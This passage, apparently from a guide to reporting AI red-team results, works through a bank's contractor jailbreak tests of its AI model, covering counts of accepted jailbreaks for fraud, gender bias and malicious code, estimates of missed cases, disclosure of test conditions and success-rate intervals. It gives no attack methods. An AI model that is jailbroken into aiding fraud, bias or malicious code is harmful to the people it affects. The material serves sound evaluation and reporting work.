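| Findings published | 50 | 30 | 20 |

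The bank needs 150 extra judgments to fill in the row on dropped attempts, and the results could change its conclusions. Contractors dropped 225 gender-bias attempts, and if 4 in 50 of those were jailbreaks, they missed about 18. For fraud, the same calculation gives about 9 missed jailbreaks among 470 dropped attempts. Samples this small leave wide margins of error, but contractors may have missed gender-bias jailbreaks more often than fraud jailbreaks.

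The bank needs to state some facts in sentences rather than table rows: who the testers were and how it paid them, whether they chose their own categories, what counted as a success and as a duplicate, and which version of the assistant they attacked, with which filters. If the bank had offered prizes, it would also need to give the rules. These disclosures don't reveal how any attack worked.

Suppose the bank's draft report contains the sentence "Fraud is the assistant's greatest weakness, accounting for half of its jailbreaks." The table supports this version instead:

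"The judges accepted 60 of our contractors' 600 jailbreak attempts for fraud, 45 of 300 for gender bias and 35 of 100 for malicious code. After removing duplicates and withholding ten malicious-code jailbreaks, we list 50 findings for fraud, 30 for gender bias and 20 for malicious code. These counts do not show how common each kind of jailbreak is."

To describe the model's weaknesses, the bank can add that attempts at malicious code succeeded most often, 35% of the time, compared with 10% for fraud. Treating attempts as independent gives 95% intervals of about 26% to 45% for malicious code and 8% to 13% for fraud. Intervals that accounted for dependence would probably be wider, since a few contractors made all 1,000 attempts and learned from each reply.
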